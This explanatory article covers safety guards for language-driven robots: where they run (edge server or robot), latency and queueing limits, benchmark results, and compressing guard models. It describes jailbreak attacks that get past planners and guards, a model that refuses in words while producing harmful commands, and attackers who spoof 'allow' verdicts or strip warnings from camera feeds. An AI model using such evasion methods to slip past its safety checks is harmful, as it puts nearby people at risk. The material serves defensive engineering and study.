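# Robot Safety Guards Split Between Edge Servers and the Robot

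## What robot safety guards do and where they can run

A robot safety guard is any component that checks a robot's instructions, plans or motions and can block or change them. Factories have used simple guards for decades, such as scanners that stop a driverless truck when someone steps in front of it. Robots that take orders in ordinary language need more than this, because large neural networks choose their movements and engineers cannot list in advance everything such a network might do. A guard can run on the robot's own computer, on a nearby server, or partly on each. Few published studies put guards in both places and measure the result, so much of the evidence comes from simulation or from studies of single components, phones, web browsers or road vehicles.

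Even a reliable robot makes mistakes often enough to need checking. Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most robots in use today repeat a single task, such as painting cars, and more versatile robots are still unreliable.

A warehouse cart with an arm, for example, fetches goods for packers. It drives at 1.5 metres per second in aisles where people walk at 1.6. It carries its own computer and can reach a more powerful server elsewhere in the building over Wi-Fi.

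### From a spoken order to a turning wheel

A worker tells the cart to take a drum to bay six and leave it by the heater. Software turns the speech into text. A planner, usually a language model or a vision-language model that also reads camera images, then breaks the order into steps: drive to the drum, grip it, drive to bay six, set it down. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation stage after the planner, which turns each step into hardware commands, and a feedback loop that returns the outcome to the planner so that it can correct itself.

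Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes the current camera images and an instruction and returns a short run of movements. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 50 movements as the typical length of a run. The robot carries them out before it calls the model again. With π0, a widely used VLA, calls take at most 100 milliseconds each and come half a second apart.

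The motors need finer commands than these, so a small controller on the robot converts the movements into forces at the joints and wheels, and adjusts those forces using sensor readings at least 100 times a second. ROSA, a system for factory robots from NVIDIA Research, runs the planner and the VLA on shared servers and leaves this fast motor loop on the robot (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026).

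A guard can intervene at several points. Before the planner, it has only the text of the order. It can refuse an order to run someone down, but the order about the drum appears harmless. Once the planner has written its steps, a guard with a camera image can connect a flammable-liquid label on the drum with the heater and block the final step. By the time the VLA proposes a motion, the drum and heater are represented as positions and speeds, and a guard can check whether the cart would pass too close to a person. After that, a guard can only limit or cut motor power.

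Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a vision-language-action model (VLA) that goes straight from images and words to motion may expose no intermediate plan or reasoning. A guard can then check only the instruction and the motion.

A harmless plan does not guarantee a harmless motion. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips and then crushes it. Huang and colleagues report a worse mismatch in BadRobot, an attack study. A language model could refuse a harmful order in words and still produce the commands to carry it out, so a guard that read only the refusal would have missed the hazard.

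Guards also differ in whether the robot waits for them. Some hold back each action until they return a verdict. ROSA's safety model runs alongside the robot's actions without holding them back. In the sample task that Jiang and colleagues describe, a vision-language model checks the robot's workspace twice a second and has 500 milliseconds to report whether it is safe, while planning and motion run on their own schedule. Such a guard doesn't delay the robot, but it can only interrupt a movement that has already begun.

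### What each kind of guard can judge

Robot engineers long equated safety with physical safety, which Sinha and colleagues define as staying out of unsafe physical states, such as collisions, falls and excessive force. They contrast this with semantic safety, which depends on what things are and how people use them. For example, a robot should not leave a blanket on a space heater or hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and measuring distances would not reveal either danger. The two kinds of safety overlap, since a blanket on a heater can start a fire, but they require different mechanisms.

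| Guard | What it takes in | How fast it must answer | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic guard | Instruction, plan, camera images | Before the step begins, or within about half a second as a periodic check | Exact distances and stopping room |
| Shield | Position, speed, nearby obstacles, proposed motion | Within one control cycle, 10 milliseconds at 100 cycles a second | What an object is, or what the task is for |
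| Safety-rated hardware | A few certified signals, such as a scanner zone or a stop button | Within a fixed, certified reaction time | Anything those signals leave out |

A semantic guard is usually itself a language or vision-language model, because whether a command is safe depends on the surroundings, and nobody can write a rule for every case. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is fine in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Because the guard relies on learned patterns, it is sometimes wrong. It may let a hazard through, which is a miss, or halt a harmless action, which is a false stop.

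Shields apply fixed rules to numbers. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics. Let *x* be the state of the machine and its surroundings, and write each physical limit as a function φ(*x*) that stays at zero or above while the limit holds. The constraint set contains every state that currently satisfies all the limits. The safe set is a smaller set within it, containing the states from which the controller can keep satisfying the limits for all future time. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall. The shield receives a desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and passes on an actual command, *u*<sub>act</sub>, which is usually identical to *u*<sub>des</sub> and otherwise as close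 to it as safety permits.

This kind of shield uses only states and commands, so it works the same way whether a command comes from a person, a VLA or a simple program, and engineers do not need to verify it again when someone retrains the VLA. However, its guarantee holds only for the mathematical model behind it. If the real cart brakes worse than in the model, for example on a wet floor, the proof no longer applies.

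Safety-rated hardware means sensors, switches and controllers that a manufacturer has built and certified to machine-safety standards. It has the least ability to interpret a situation but the strongest enforcement. When the scanner on the cart detects something in a zone, the controller cuts the motor power, whether the object is a child or a cardboard box. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the same trade-off for conversational systems, where guards offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement over a narrow range. A robot needs broad coverage to handle hazards like the drum by the heater, and strong enforcement to protect a person who steps out from behind a shelf.

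### Simple controllers behind complex ones

The idea of backing up an unverified controller with a simple, trusted one dates from the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to replace control software while the plant kept running. Standard practice was to run identical copies on several computers and use the majority's output, but identical copies share design errors. Voting also produced an "upgrade paradox", in which installing a better program on a minority of the computers changed nothing, while installing a faulty one on the majority brought the system down.

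Their answer, the Simplex architecture, lets the programs differ. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which a high-performance controller normally runs the machine and needs no safety or stability guarantee. The backup is a second controller that is slower or clumsier but proven to keep the machine stable. A decision module monitors the machine and the proposed actions, switches to the backup when danger approaches, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains one version of the module's test, which assumes that the high-performance controller keeps command for one more control interval and the backup then takes over. If the machine would stay safe, the command may pass. Sha and his colleagues demonstrated the principle on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must keep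 balanced upright, and invited their audience to put any bugs they liked into the control software.

The best real examples come from aircraft. The Boeing 777's normal flight controller is complex and new. Its backup uses control laws from the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the backup can handle, according to Sha in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The complex controller can also be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues recount how, in May 2016, a student pilot fainted in an F-16 over Arizona and the aircraft dived. An automatic system, fitted less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

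Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the designers planned for. The timing requirement limits where a guard can run, because a backup controller on a server can't help the cart during a Wi-Fi dropout.

Factories came to rely on machine-safety controllers, certified computers that read stop buttons, light curtains and scanners and limit or cut a machine's power. Guards for robots that take orders through language models followed from about 2025. One of them, RoboGuard, checks a robot's plan before the robot acts on it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends the older approach, a Simplex-style layer that lets the learned controller act only while the conditions for its safety hold. A shield fits this approach well,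 but a semantic guard fits it badly because it is a large learned model that nobody has verified, and no simple test can confirm its verdict.

### Cloud, edge server and robot

A guard can run in the cloud, on an edge server or on the robot. These places differ in their distance from the robot and in computing power. The cloud is a data centre that may be hundreds of kilometres away. An edge server is a computer near the robot, in the same building or at the mobile network's local site, which the robot reaches over a network. An on-robot guard uses the robot's own hardware and needs no network.

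In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated how long one call to π0 would take in different places. It would take about 53 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor, a computer made to fit inside robots, and about 8 milliseconds on a data-centre chip in a nearby server, including the trip over Wi-Fi 7. With the same chip in a distant cloud behind a 4G connection, it would take 273 milliseconds. These are best-case predictions from a model of the hardware, and an optimised real system reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. Adamopoulos and colleagues measured response times and also found nearby servers faster, with servers on Wi-Fi 7 responding up to about three times faster than a Jetson Thor on the robot. Both comparisons concern VLAs, but a semantic guard that runs a model of similar size faces much the same choice. A shield needs so little computing that the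 network trip would only slow it down.

Research papers use "edge" for both the robot's own computer and a separate server nearby. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured 18 VLAs on "edge hardware", meaning the robot's own computer, and found delays from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds per call on a Jetson Thor. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) also uses "edge" for the robot's own computer, which reads the camera and moves the robot while a planner runs in the cloud. Adamopoulos and colleagues use the word both ways, for "edge GPUs" inside robots and for the "local edge server" in the factory. A reader who applies a result for one kind of edge to the other may misjudge the computing power, the network delay and what happens when the connection fails. Here, "edge server" always means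 a computer separate from the robot.

### When a guard gives no answer, or a false one

Sha and colleagues sort a machine's conditions into operational states, in which it works properly; mishap states, in which it does damage or injures someone; and hazardous states, which fall between the two. A fail-safe system does no damage when part of it breaks. A safe state is the condition a robot enters when it can no longer verify that acting is safe. For the cart, that will often mean standing still with the arm holding its load.

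Fail-closed and fail-open describe what happens when a guard gives no verdict. A fail-closed system blocks the action and a fail-open system lets it proceed, just as an electric lock can be designed to stay shut or release in a power cut. Fail-closed is usually safer, but if the verdict is missing when an arm is halfway through lifting a drum, blocking the next movement leaves the drum in the air. A robot therefore needs a safe state as well as a rule for missing verdicts.

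Guards can stop responding or give wrong answers because of faults or attacks. Faults are accidental, such as a delayed network message, a program crash or a camera failure. Engineers can estimate how often faults occur and design for them, for instance with a watchdog, a timer that triggers a fallback when an expected message does not arrive. An attacker chooses when to act and tries to make everything look normal. If an attacker controls a server and keeps sending "allow" on schedule, the watchdog will not trigger the fallback as it would after a crash.

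Liu and colleagues explain that manipulating information the robot's model trusts can be enough for an attack, so an attacker may not need to break into the motor controller or any other part of the robot. Sinha and colleagues add that models too large for the robot's own computer depend on a network link, and someone who controls that link could remove warning signs from the camera images before they reach the model.

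The original Simplex design guarded only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) extended it to malicious software in that controller and described a variant that moves the safety controller and the decision module onto a separate chip. Separate hardware does not remove every shared weakness, and neither does adding copies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that replicated systems remain open to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. When one cause disables or misleads several layers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, if the cart's shield and the semantic guard on the server rely on the same camera, grease on the lens can impair both.

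## Guards that run on a nearby edge server

An edge server can hold a larger guard model than most robots can, and it runs on mains power. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) measured the software that mobile robots with arms use for mapping, planning, navigation and grasping. Together, these programs needed at least 50 gigabytes of memory without a guard. A Jetson Orin, a common robot computer, had only 32 gigabytes. The newer Jetson Thor had enough memory, but they estimated that moving the computing off one of their test robots would let it run several hours longer on a charge.

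Larger models also make fewer mistakes about danger. In *Beyond Link Quality*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave two vision-language models pictures from a robot's camera and asked whether the robot could safely move on, and why. A model with 3 billion parameters, small enough for the robot's own computer, gave a wrong safety verdict, such as calling an unsafe path safe, in 9 to 11% of its answers. A 7-billion-parameter model on a server was wrong in about 5%. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the smaller model was also more heavily compressed.

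A server can also combine information from the whole building. It can detect that two carts with individually harmless plans will meet in the same narrow doorway, which neither cart could predict from its own plan. It can also use ceiling cameras to detect a person behind a shelf whom no cart can see. Rules are easier to maintain because they are stored in one place. When a warehouse starts to store solvents in bay six, an engineer changes one rule on the server instead of updating every cart, including those that are switched off. But a badly written rule, or an attacker who takes over the server, affects every cart at once.

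### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard uses a large language model to turn general safety rules into specific constraints for the place where the robot is working. A conventional algorithm then enforces these constraints.

Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard a short list of rules in ordinary language, such as "keep flammable materials away from heat", and a description of the actions the robot can perform. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives the robot's world model, a map of known places and objects. The language model uses the map to turn the rules into specific constraints. If the map contains a drum of flammable liquid and a heater in bay six, the rule about heat becomes a constraint on where the drum may go.

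This language model never receives the user's instruction, so an attacker who has found words that make the planner misbehave can't use them on the guard. However, the model depends on the map. If the robot has not detected the heater, or has recorded the drum as a water barrel, the model lacks the information it needs to write the constraint.

RoboGuard expresses its constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen, or never happen, over a sequence of steps. For the warehouse cart, one constraint might look like this:

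G ¬(carrying(drum) ∧ at(heater))

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that the cart must never be at the heater while carrying the drum. The cart may still carry the drum elsewhere and visit the heater with an empty gripper. A simpler rule that banned the drum or the heater altogether would block both.

The second stage compares the planner's steps with the constraints. If the plan satisfies all of them, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for the plan closest to the original that satisfies them. The cart might still fetch the drum and drive towards bay six, but stop before it reaches the heater. No language model takes part in this stage, so its result reliably respects the constraints, but the stage doesn't catch mistakes in the constraints themselves.

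RoboGuard's developers tested it in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, using attacks meant to make the planner produce harmful plans. The guard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from about 92% to below 3%, and the robot did just as well on safe tasks. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model, which ran in the cloud and not on an edge server. The results are therefore evidence of how well a large model can judge plans when it runs away from the robot, but not of how quickly a server in the building would respond.

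### Six guards under the same attacks

Developers usually test a guard on tasks they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, ran the same tests on six guards in a household simulator. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 harmful ones involving hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. They altered the harmful instructions using five kinds of attack to get them past the robot's planner.

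The benchmark reports two measures of protection. The bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guard never stepped in. The hazard rate is the share in which the harm happened in the simulator. The hazard rate is usually lower because a robot may try to do something harmful, such as start a fire, and fail.

The table gives results for guards that read only text. The bypass rates, hazard rates and times come from runs with GPT-4o as the robot's planner. The refusals of safe tasks come from runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner.

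| Guard | What it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard rate | Safe tasks refused | Guard's own time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 47.7% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | 0.1–0.6 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 18.4% | 0.1–0.6 s |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33.1% | 19.7% | 18.1% | 0.1–0.6 s |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.0% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 0.1–0.6 s |
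| MADRA | Instruction | 22.1% | 13.4% | 5.7% | 9.7 s |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82.1% | 23.9% | 3.3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.7% | Almost none |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 74.9% | 22.8 s |

Every guard reduced harm, but none did well on everything. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to reason about each action just before the robot performs it, gave the best protection but was close to unusable. With GPT-4o as the planner, it blocked 91% of safe tasks, and the robot completed only 11% of them, compared with 65% without a guard. AgentSpec, which only matches actions against fixed rules, took almost no time but let most attacks through. Llama Guard and EMBGuard each make a single quick call to a model trained for safety checks, and models of this kind may also fit on the robot itself. MADRA has several language-model agents debate each instruction,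 which takes almost 10 seconds.

RoboGuard did far worse on this benchmark than in its developers' own tests. Those tests counted the unsafe plans that the robot carried out, while the benchmark measured the harm that resulted. The benchmark also covers many household hazards, and RoboGuard can only enforce rules that someone has written for it.

Its results are also hard to reconcile with each other. RoboGuard missed 82% of the attacks but halved the hazard rate, from about 48% to 24%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to replanning, in which the guard sends a rejected plan back to the planner for another attempt. But if RoboGuard stepped in during only 18% of the attacks, it could have lowered the hazard rate by at most 18 percentage points, to about 30%. The benchmark most likely counted some attacks as bypasses even though RoboGuard had made the planner change its plan.

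The benchmark also compares checks made before the planner starts (the perception stage) with checks of the finished plan (the planning stage). When Llama Guard blocked an attack at the perception stage, the episode lasted 2 to 6% as long as the same task without a guard. At the planning stage, it lasted 30 to 88% as long, because the planner had already run. Planning-stage checks also refused more safe tasks, perhaps because a list of physical actions sounds more alarming out of context than the request behind it.

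On average, the perception checks also missed slightly fewer attacks, but their results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Llama Guard's bypass rate at the perception stage ranged from 15% to 67% across the five attacks and was highest for instructions that made the harmful task sound innocent. At the planning stage, it ranged only from 41% to 48%. A plan to start a fire has to include the steps that start it, however the instruction is worded. A server with time for both checks could use the perception check to reject obvious cases early and the planning check to catch disguised ones, although the robot would then face false stops from both.

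Adding the camera image made the protection worse. EMBGuard's bypass rate at the planning stage rose from 38% to 66%, and Llama Guard's rose from 44% to 66%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes the model more likely to judge a task safe. The same effect led to fewer refusals of safe tasks. The benchmark's harmful instructions mostly describe the danger in words, which may favour text-only guards. A guard still needs information about the scene, from images or a reliable map, to catch hazards like the drum by the heater. These results show that passing a picture to an existing guard model is not a dependable way to provide it.

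### Why moving a model nearer may not make it fast

A guard that takes seven seconds to check a plan is tolerable before a long task begins, but too slow to help with a hazard that appears while the cart is moving. Running the model on a nearby server instead of in a distant cloud reduces network delay, but not the time the model takes to run.

Running a guard on a nearby edge server may be only slightly faster than running it in the cloud. *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) describes a test at the University of Leeds in which a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters received video from a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and answered questions about the robot's surroundings. An answer took 1,600 milliseconds on average with the model on an edge server and 1,685 with the same model in the cloud. The model did not act as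 a guard, but a semantic guard of the same size would do similar computing.

Generating the text of the answer took at least 1,360 milliseconds on the edge server, over 85% of the total time. Even without any other delay, including the network trip, a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second would have travelled about 2 metres before the answer arrived. In the 85 milliseconds saved, it would have travelled about 13 centimetres. The comparison also reflects differences in hardware and model, because the edge server ran a compressed version of the model on a single modest graphics chip, while NVIDIA's cloud service ran its own copy on its own machines. Faster hardware in the cloud may have made up for some of the longer network trip.

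Using a smaller model reduced the response time more than shortening the distance the data travelled. A model with 2 billion parameters on the same edge server answered in less than half the time that the large model took in the cloud. However, it was less accurate, answering 28% of a public set of questions about robots handling objects correctly, compared with 41% for the large model. On the questions that Ahmad and colleagues collected with the G1, it was good at noticing people but worse than the large model on spatial relations and on moving around people, both of which matter for a safety guard.

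The server's hardware matters more than its location. *LLM-empowered Cyber-Physical Systems by Integrating Local and Remote Inference* (Chen, 2025) ran the same small language model on three machines. It took 1.1 seconds on a small robot computer, 0.9 on an ordinary desktop that served as the edge server, and 0.6 on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip that stood in for the cloud. A larger model on that laptop took 1.7 seconds, longer than the small one on the robot. Chen used only the prompt "hello", so the times show only the general pattern. The gain can be large when the server's chip is much faster than the robot's. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), one decision took 590 milliseconds on the robot and 165 with help from a server.

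Shorter answers also save time, because language models produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time. On the server that Shin and colleagues used, the 7-billion-parameter model took about 0.25 seconds for answers of up to 16 tokens and about 1.8 seconds for answers of up to 128 tokens. A guard could therefore answer several times sooner if it returned "allow" or "block" before writing its explanation, but a model that normally reasons in writing before it decides would lose that step.

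### Waiting behind other robots

All these times assume that the server is free when a request arrives. A server that checks several robots is often busy, and the wait grows much faster than the load.

Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and the server handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Each takes *S* seconds on average. The server is then busy for a share ρ = λ*S* of the time, which engineers call its utilisation. Let *W* be the average time from sending a request to getting the answer. A new request finds, on average, λ*W* others ahead of it, including the one in progress. If service times are random too, in such a way that the time a request has already taken says nothing about the time it still needs, each of those requests will need another *S* seconds on average. The new request then needs *S* seconds of its own:

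*W* = λ*W* × *S* + *S* = ρ*W* + *S*, so *W* = *S* / (1 − ρ)

With a service time of 160 milliseconds, the average response takes 320 milliseconds when the server is busy half the time and 1.6 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time. Requests spend all of the extra time waiting for the server.

For a guard, the slow answers matter more than the average. Under the same assumptions, the chance that an answer takes longer than *t* seconds is e<sup>−*t*/*W*</sup>. If the robot needs an answer within 500 milliseconds, about 21% arrive too late at 50% utilisation and 73% at 90%. The time a guard model takes per check often varies less than the formula assumes, which shortens the queue. If every check took exactly 160 milliseconds, the average response time would be 240 milliseconds at 50% utilisation and 880 at 90%. The average would still rise steeply as the server approached full load.

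A few robots can overload a server. A cart that requests two checks per second, at 160 milliseconds each, uses 32% of the server's time, so three carts use 96%. With a fourth, requests arrive faster than the server can answer them, and the queue grows until something discards requests or slows the carts down.

Shin and colleagues measured a queue of this kind on a real private 5G network. The server answered one request at a time, and each of the other clients, which were simulated, sent its next question as soon as it received an answer. The median response took 0.83 seconds with no other clients and 10.1 seconds with ten. The formula for random arrivals does not apply here, because the queue can't grow without limit when clients wait for each answer. A simple count comes close to the measured result: the robot's question and the ten ahead of it, at about 0.83 seconds each, take roughly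 nine seconds. In the same experiments, a busy server made it worthwhile to run the vision-language model on the robot instead, but a weak radio signal seldom did.

Servers can shorten the queue by processing several requests in a batch. Pohland and colleagues found that a powerful data-centre chip took 1.22 seconds to process one request to a vision-language model and only 1.37 seconds to process four at once. The gain depends on the type of model, and an image model that outlines objects took almost exactly four times as long to process four requests as one. Larger batches also take longer to return a response. In *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026), the median response time of a vision-language-action (VLA) model rose from 249 milliseconds with 8 requests in a batch to 1.03 seconds with 64.

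A guard may also share the chip with non-urgent programs. When Pohland and colleagues ran a mapping program beside a VLA on one chip, the VLA's response time rose by 75% under one common method of sharing and by 230% under another. Reserving 90% of the chip for the VLA cut the increase to 3%, but the mapping program then took more than three times as long per image. A guard needs a similar reserved share, or an unrelated job on the same server can delay its verdicts.

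The number of robots a server can protect therefore depends on the deadline. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) defines "effective robot capacity" as the largest number of robots that one chip can serve at once while meeting set limits on delay and reliability. With a deadline of 0.25 seconds, the two-chip server in *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* missed its reliability target even with eight robots, the smallest group tested. Both studies served VLAs, not guards. The same measure can be used for guards, but they need a stricter limit on late answers because a late movement makes a robot hesitate, while a late "block" can let it hit someone.

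### Delays on the wireless link

On a good private network, the wireless link adds little delay. Seisa, Pagliari and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of a 5G-Connected Edge-Controlled Aerial Robot*, flew a drone in a working mine in northern Sweden while its main controller ran on computers at the site. Messages from the drone to the server took 9.5 milliseconds on average and 34 at most, and messages back took 6.5 on average and 27 at most. The mine had set aside part of its 5G network for traffic that needed short delays, and the drone worked out its own position on board, so it sent only about 2 megabits per second. A guard that needs live images requires far more data. Lossless video from the three cameras that Pohland and colleagues used with a pair of robot arms needed about 100 megabits per second.

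Movement makes the delays less predictable. *TARMM* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured round trips between smartphones and an edge server in a university building. On 5G, most took 15 to 40 milliseconds. 99% took no more than about 40 milliseconds for phones that stayed still, but no more than 124 milliseconds for a phone carried around the floor. When a phone passed from one radio cell to the next, some messages were lost, and one round trip took more than 1.5 seconds. The building's Wi-Fi did worse than its 5G, with many round trips above 200 milliseconds even in light traffic.

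Other Wi-Fi networks do much better. Pohland and colleagues measured round trips of a few milliseconds on an idle Wi-Fi 6 network, and averages of up to about 25 milliseconds when other clients were sending robot traffic. Delays of this size can still matter to a moving robot. When they added a widely varying delay that averaged 10 milliseconds in each direction, a small wheeled robot's success rate at avoiding an unexpected obstacle fell from 100% to 80%. The server ran the obstacle-mapping program in that test, so delayed data made the robot turn late.

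A guard that the robot seldom contacts faces another delay. Shin and colleagues found that after 11 to 20 seconds without traffic, the 5G modem had often entered a power-saving state, and reconnecting added about 300 milliseconds to the next request. A cart that contacts the guard only when it starts a new step could face this delay repeatedly, unless it sends a small message every few seconds to keep the connection open. Those messages would not prevent a gap between radio cells like the one Yan and colleagues recorded. During that 1.5-second gap, the cart would travel more than 2 metres, and only an onboard guard could stop it.

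## Guards that run on the robot

An on-robot guard needs no network, but it has to fit on a computer that is already busy. Developers have tried small language models that check orders and plans, filters that adjust motions, and separate hardware that can stop the robot by itself.

### Sharing the robot's computer

The VLA alone can overload a robot's computer. *RoboECC* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that unoptimised VLAs produce 1 to 3 actions per second on "edge devices", meaning the robot's own computer. Real-time control needs about 30. OpenVLA, a widely used model, took 1,119 milliseconds per step on a Jetson Orin and 629 on a Jetson Thor, even with both computers in their highest-power mode. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart would travel 1.7 metres during one step on the Orin and 0.9 metres on the Thor.

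The chip spends much of this time reading memory. OpenVLA produces each action as a series of tokens, and for every token the chip reads almost all of the model's 14.1 gigabytes. The Orin's memory delivers about 205 gigabytes per second, so reading alone takes roughly 70 milliseconds per token. A guard that is also a language model has the same problem. With 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, it would occupy 16 gigabytes and need almost 80 milliseconds per token. While the chip reads the guard's weights, the VLA has to wait or share the connection to memory.

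Zheng and colleagues consider storage space less of a problem because Orin and Thor computers have 32 to 128 gigabytes and a VLA rarely fills them. But the smallest of these computers could not hold all the programs that Pohland and colleagues measured, even without a guard. The guard also uses battery power, even if it never blocks anything. At 10 watts, it uses 80 watt-hours over an eight-hour shift.

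A very small guard can run on the robot's CPU, which leaves the graphics chip to the VLA. The guard and the VLA still compete for battery power and, on many robot computers, memory.

### Shrinking a semantic guard

Developers have three main ways to shrink a guard model. Distillation trains a small "student" model to copy the verdicts of a large "teacher". Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little.

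Distillation can preserve most of a guard's accuracy, at least for text, as da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) found in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. Their teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 prompts as safe or as one of seven categories of harm. They trained several small models on these labels, then scored the teacher and students on other prompts with independent labels, so that copying the teacher's mistakes would not raise a student's score.

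Safe prompts made up 68% of the training data, so a student model could look accurate by calling almost everything safe. The researchers therefore gave the rarer, harmful categories extra weight. Without this weighting, one of the smallest students caught only 26% of harmful prompts, down from 49%.

The table compares the teacher with two of the students. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect guard scores 1.

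| Guard | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | F1 for physical harm | Time per prompt on a desktop CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | 0.78 | Typically seconds |
| Qwen2.5 (student) | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 0.70 | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT (student) | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 0.70 | 24 ms |

The Qwen student caught almost as many harmful prompts as its teacher and raised slightly fewer false alarms. DistilBERT caught more but also blocked twice as many harmless prompts. Both students lost more accuracy on physical harm, the category closest to a robot's work. Qwen's accuracy figures come from the full-precision model, but its time comes from a version with 8-bit weights, which has slightly different scores.

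Even the teacher missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. The researchers favoured harmless prompts that looked dangerous, so a guard should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary orders than on these. None of the seven categories covers a flammable drum next to a heater, since the physical-harm category concerns instructions for violence and weapons. A robot maker could use the same method with a teacher that labels warehouse plans, but the students would then also miss any warehouse hazards the teacher misses.

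Quantisation reliably saves memory but may not make a model faster. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, tested six small language models, none of them guards, on a modest data-centre graphics chip. One was already in 4-bit form, and four of the other five produced text more slowly after conversion to 4 bits. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, shrank from 2.9 to 1.1 gigabytes, but its time per token rose from 43 to 96 milliseconds. Only Phi-3.5-mini became faster, from 83 to 47 milliseconds. A likely reason for the slowdown is that the software had to convert the 4-bit weights back into a longer format before the chip could calculate with them. Hardware and software that calculate directly with short weights may do better, so a robot maker needs to time the compressed guard on the actual robot.

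Quantisation lowered the five models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 1 to 4 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether the models still refused harmful requests, and no model's result changed by more than one prompt. But they used only ten prompts, which is too few to show whether quantisation weakens safety.

Pruning could make a language model refuse harmful requests less often, even though it still writes fluently. A common method removes the weights closest to zero, and Huang, Li and colleagues argue that these may include the few weights the model uses to recognise such requests. A dedicated guard should be at less risk if its developers test it on harmful prompts after each cut, since it is built only to recognise harm.

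### How well small guards work

Several recent guards with fewer than 1 billion parameters come close to much larger ones on text benchmarks. The guard in *GLiGuard* (2026) has 0.3 billion parameters, and its average F1 score was 1.4 points out of 100 below that of the best model, which was much larger. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guard with 0.6 billion parameters came second in its developers' comparison on prompts, ahead of some guards with 4 billion. However, *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards and found that larger versions within a family consistently detected more. Differences in training and design can outweigh size across families.

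A guard's setting can matter as much as the choice of model. *CHILLGuard* (2026) reports that, on Chinese text, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 49 on its loose setting and 76 on its strict setting in one group of harm categories.

A stricter guard raises more false alarms, as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) found for a guard that uses BERT, a small and older language model. At its normal threshold, the guard caught 86% of harmful prompts, and 93% of its alarms were correct. At a threshold low enough to catch every harmful prompt in the test, only 63% of its alarms were correct. The published figures imply equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from 6% to 59%, a rate at which a warehouse would soon switch the guard off.

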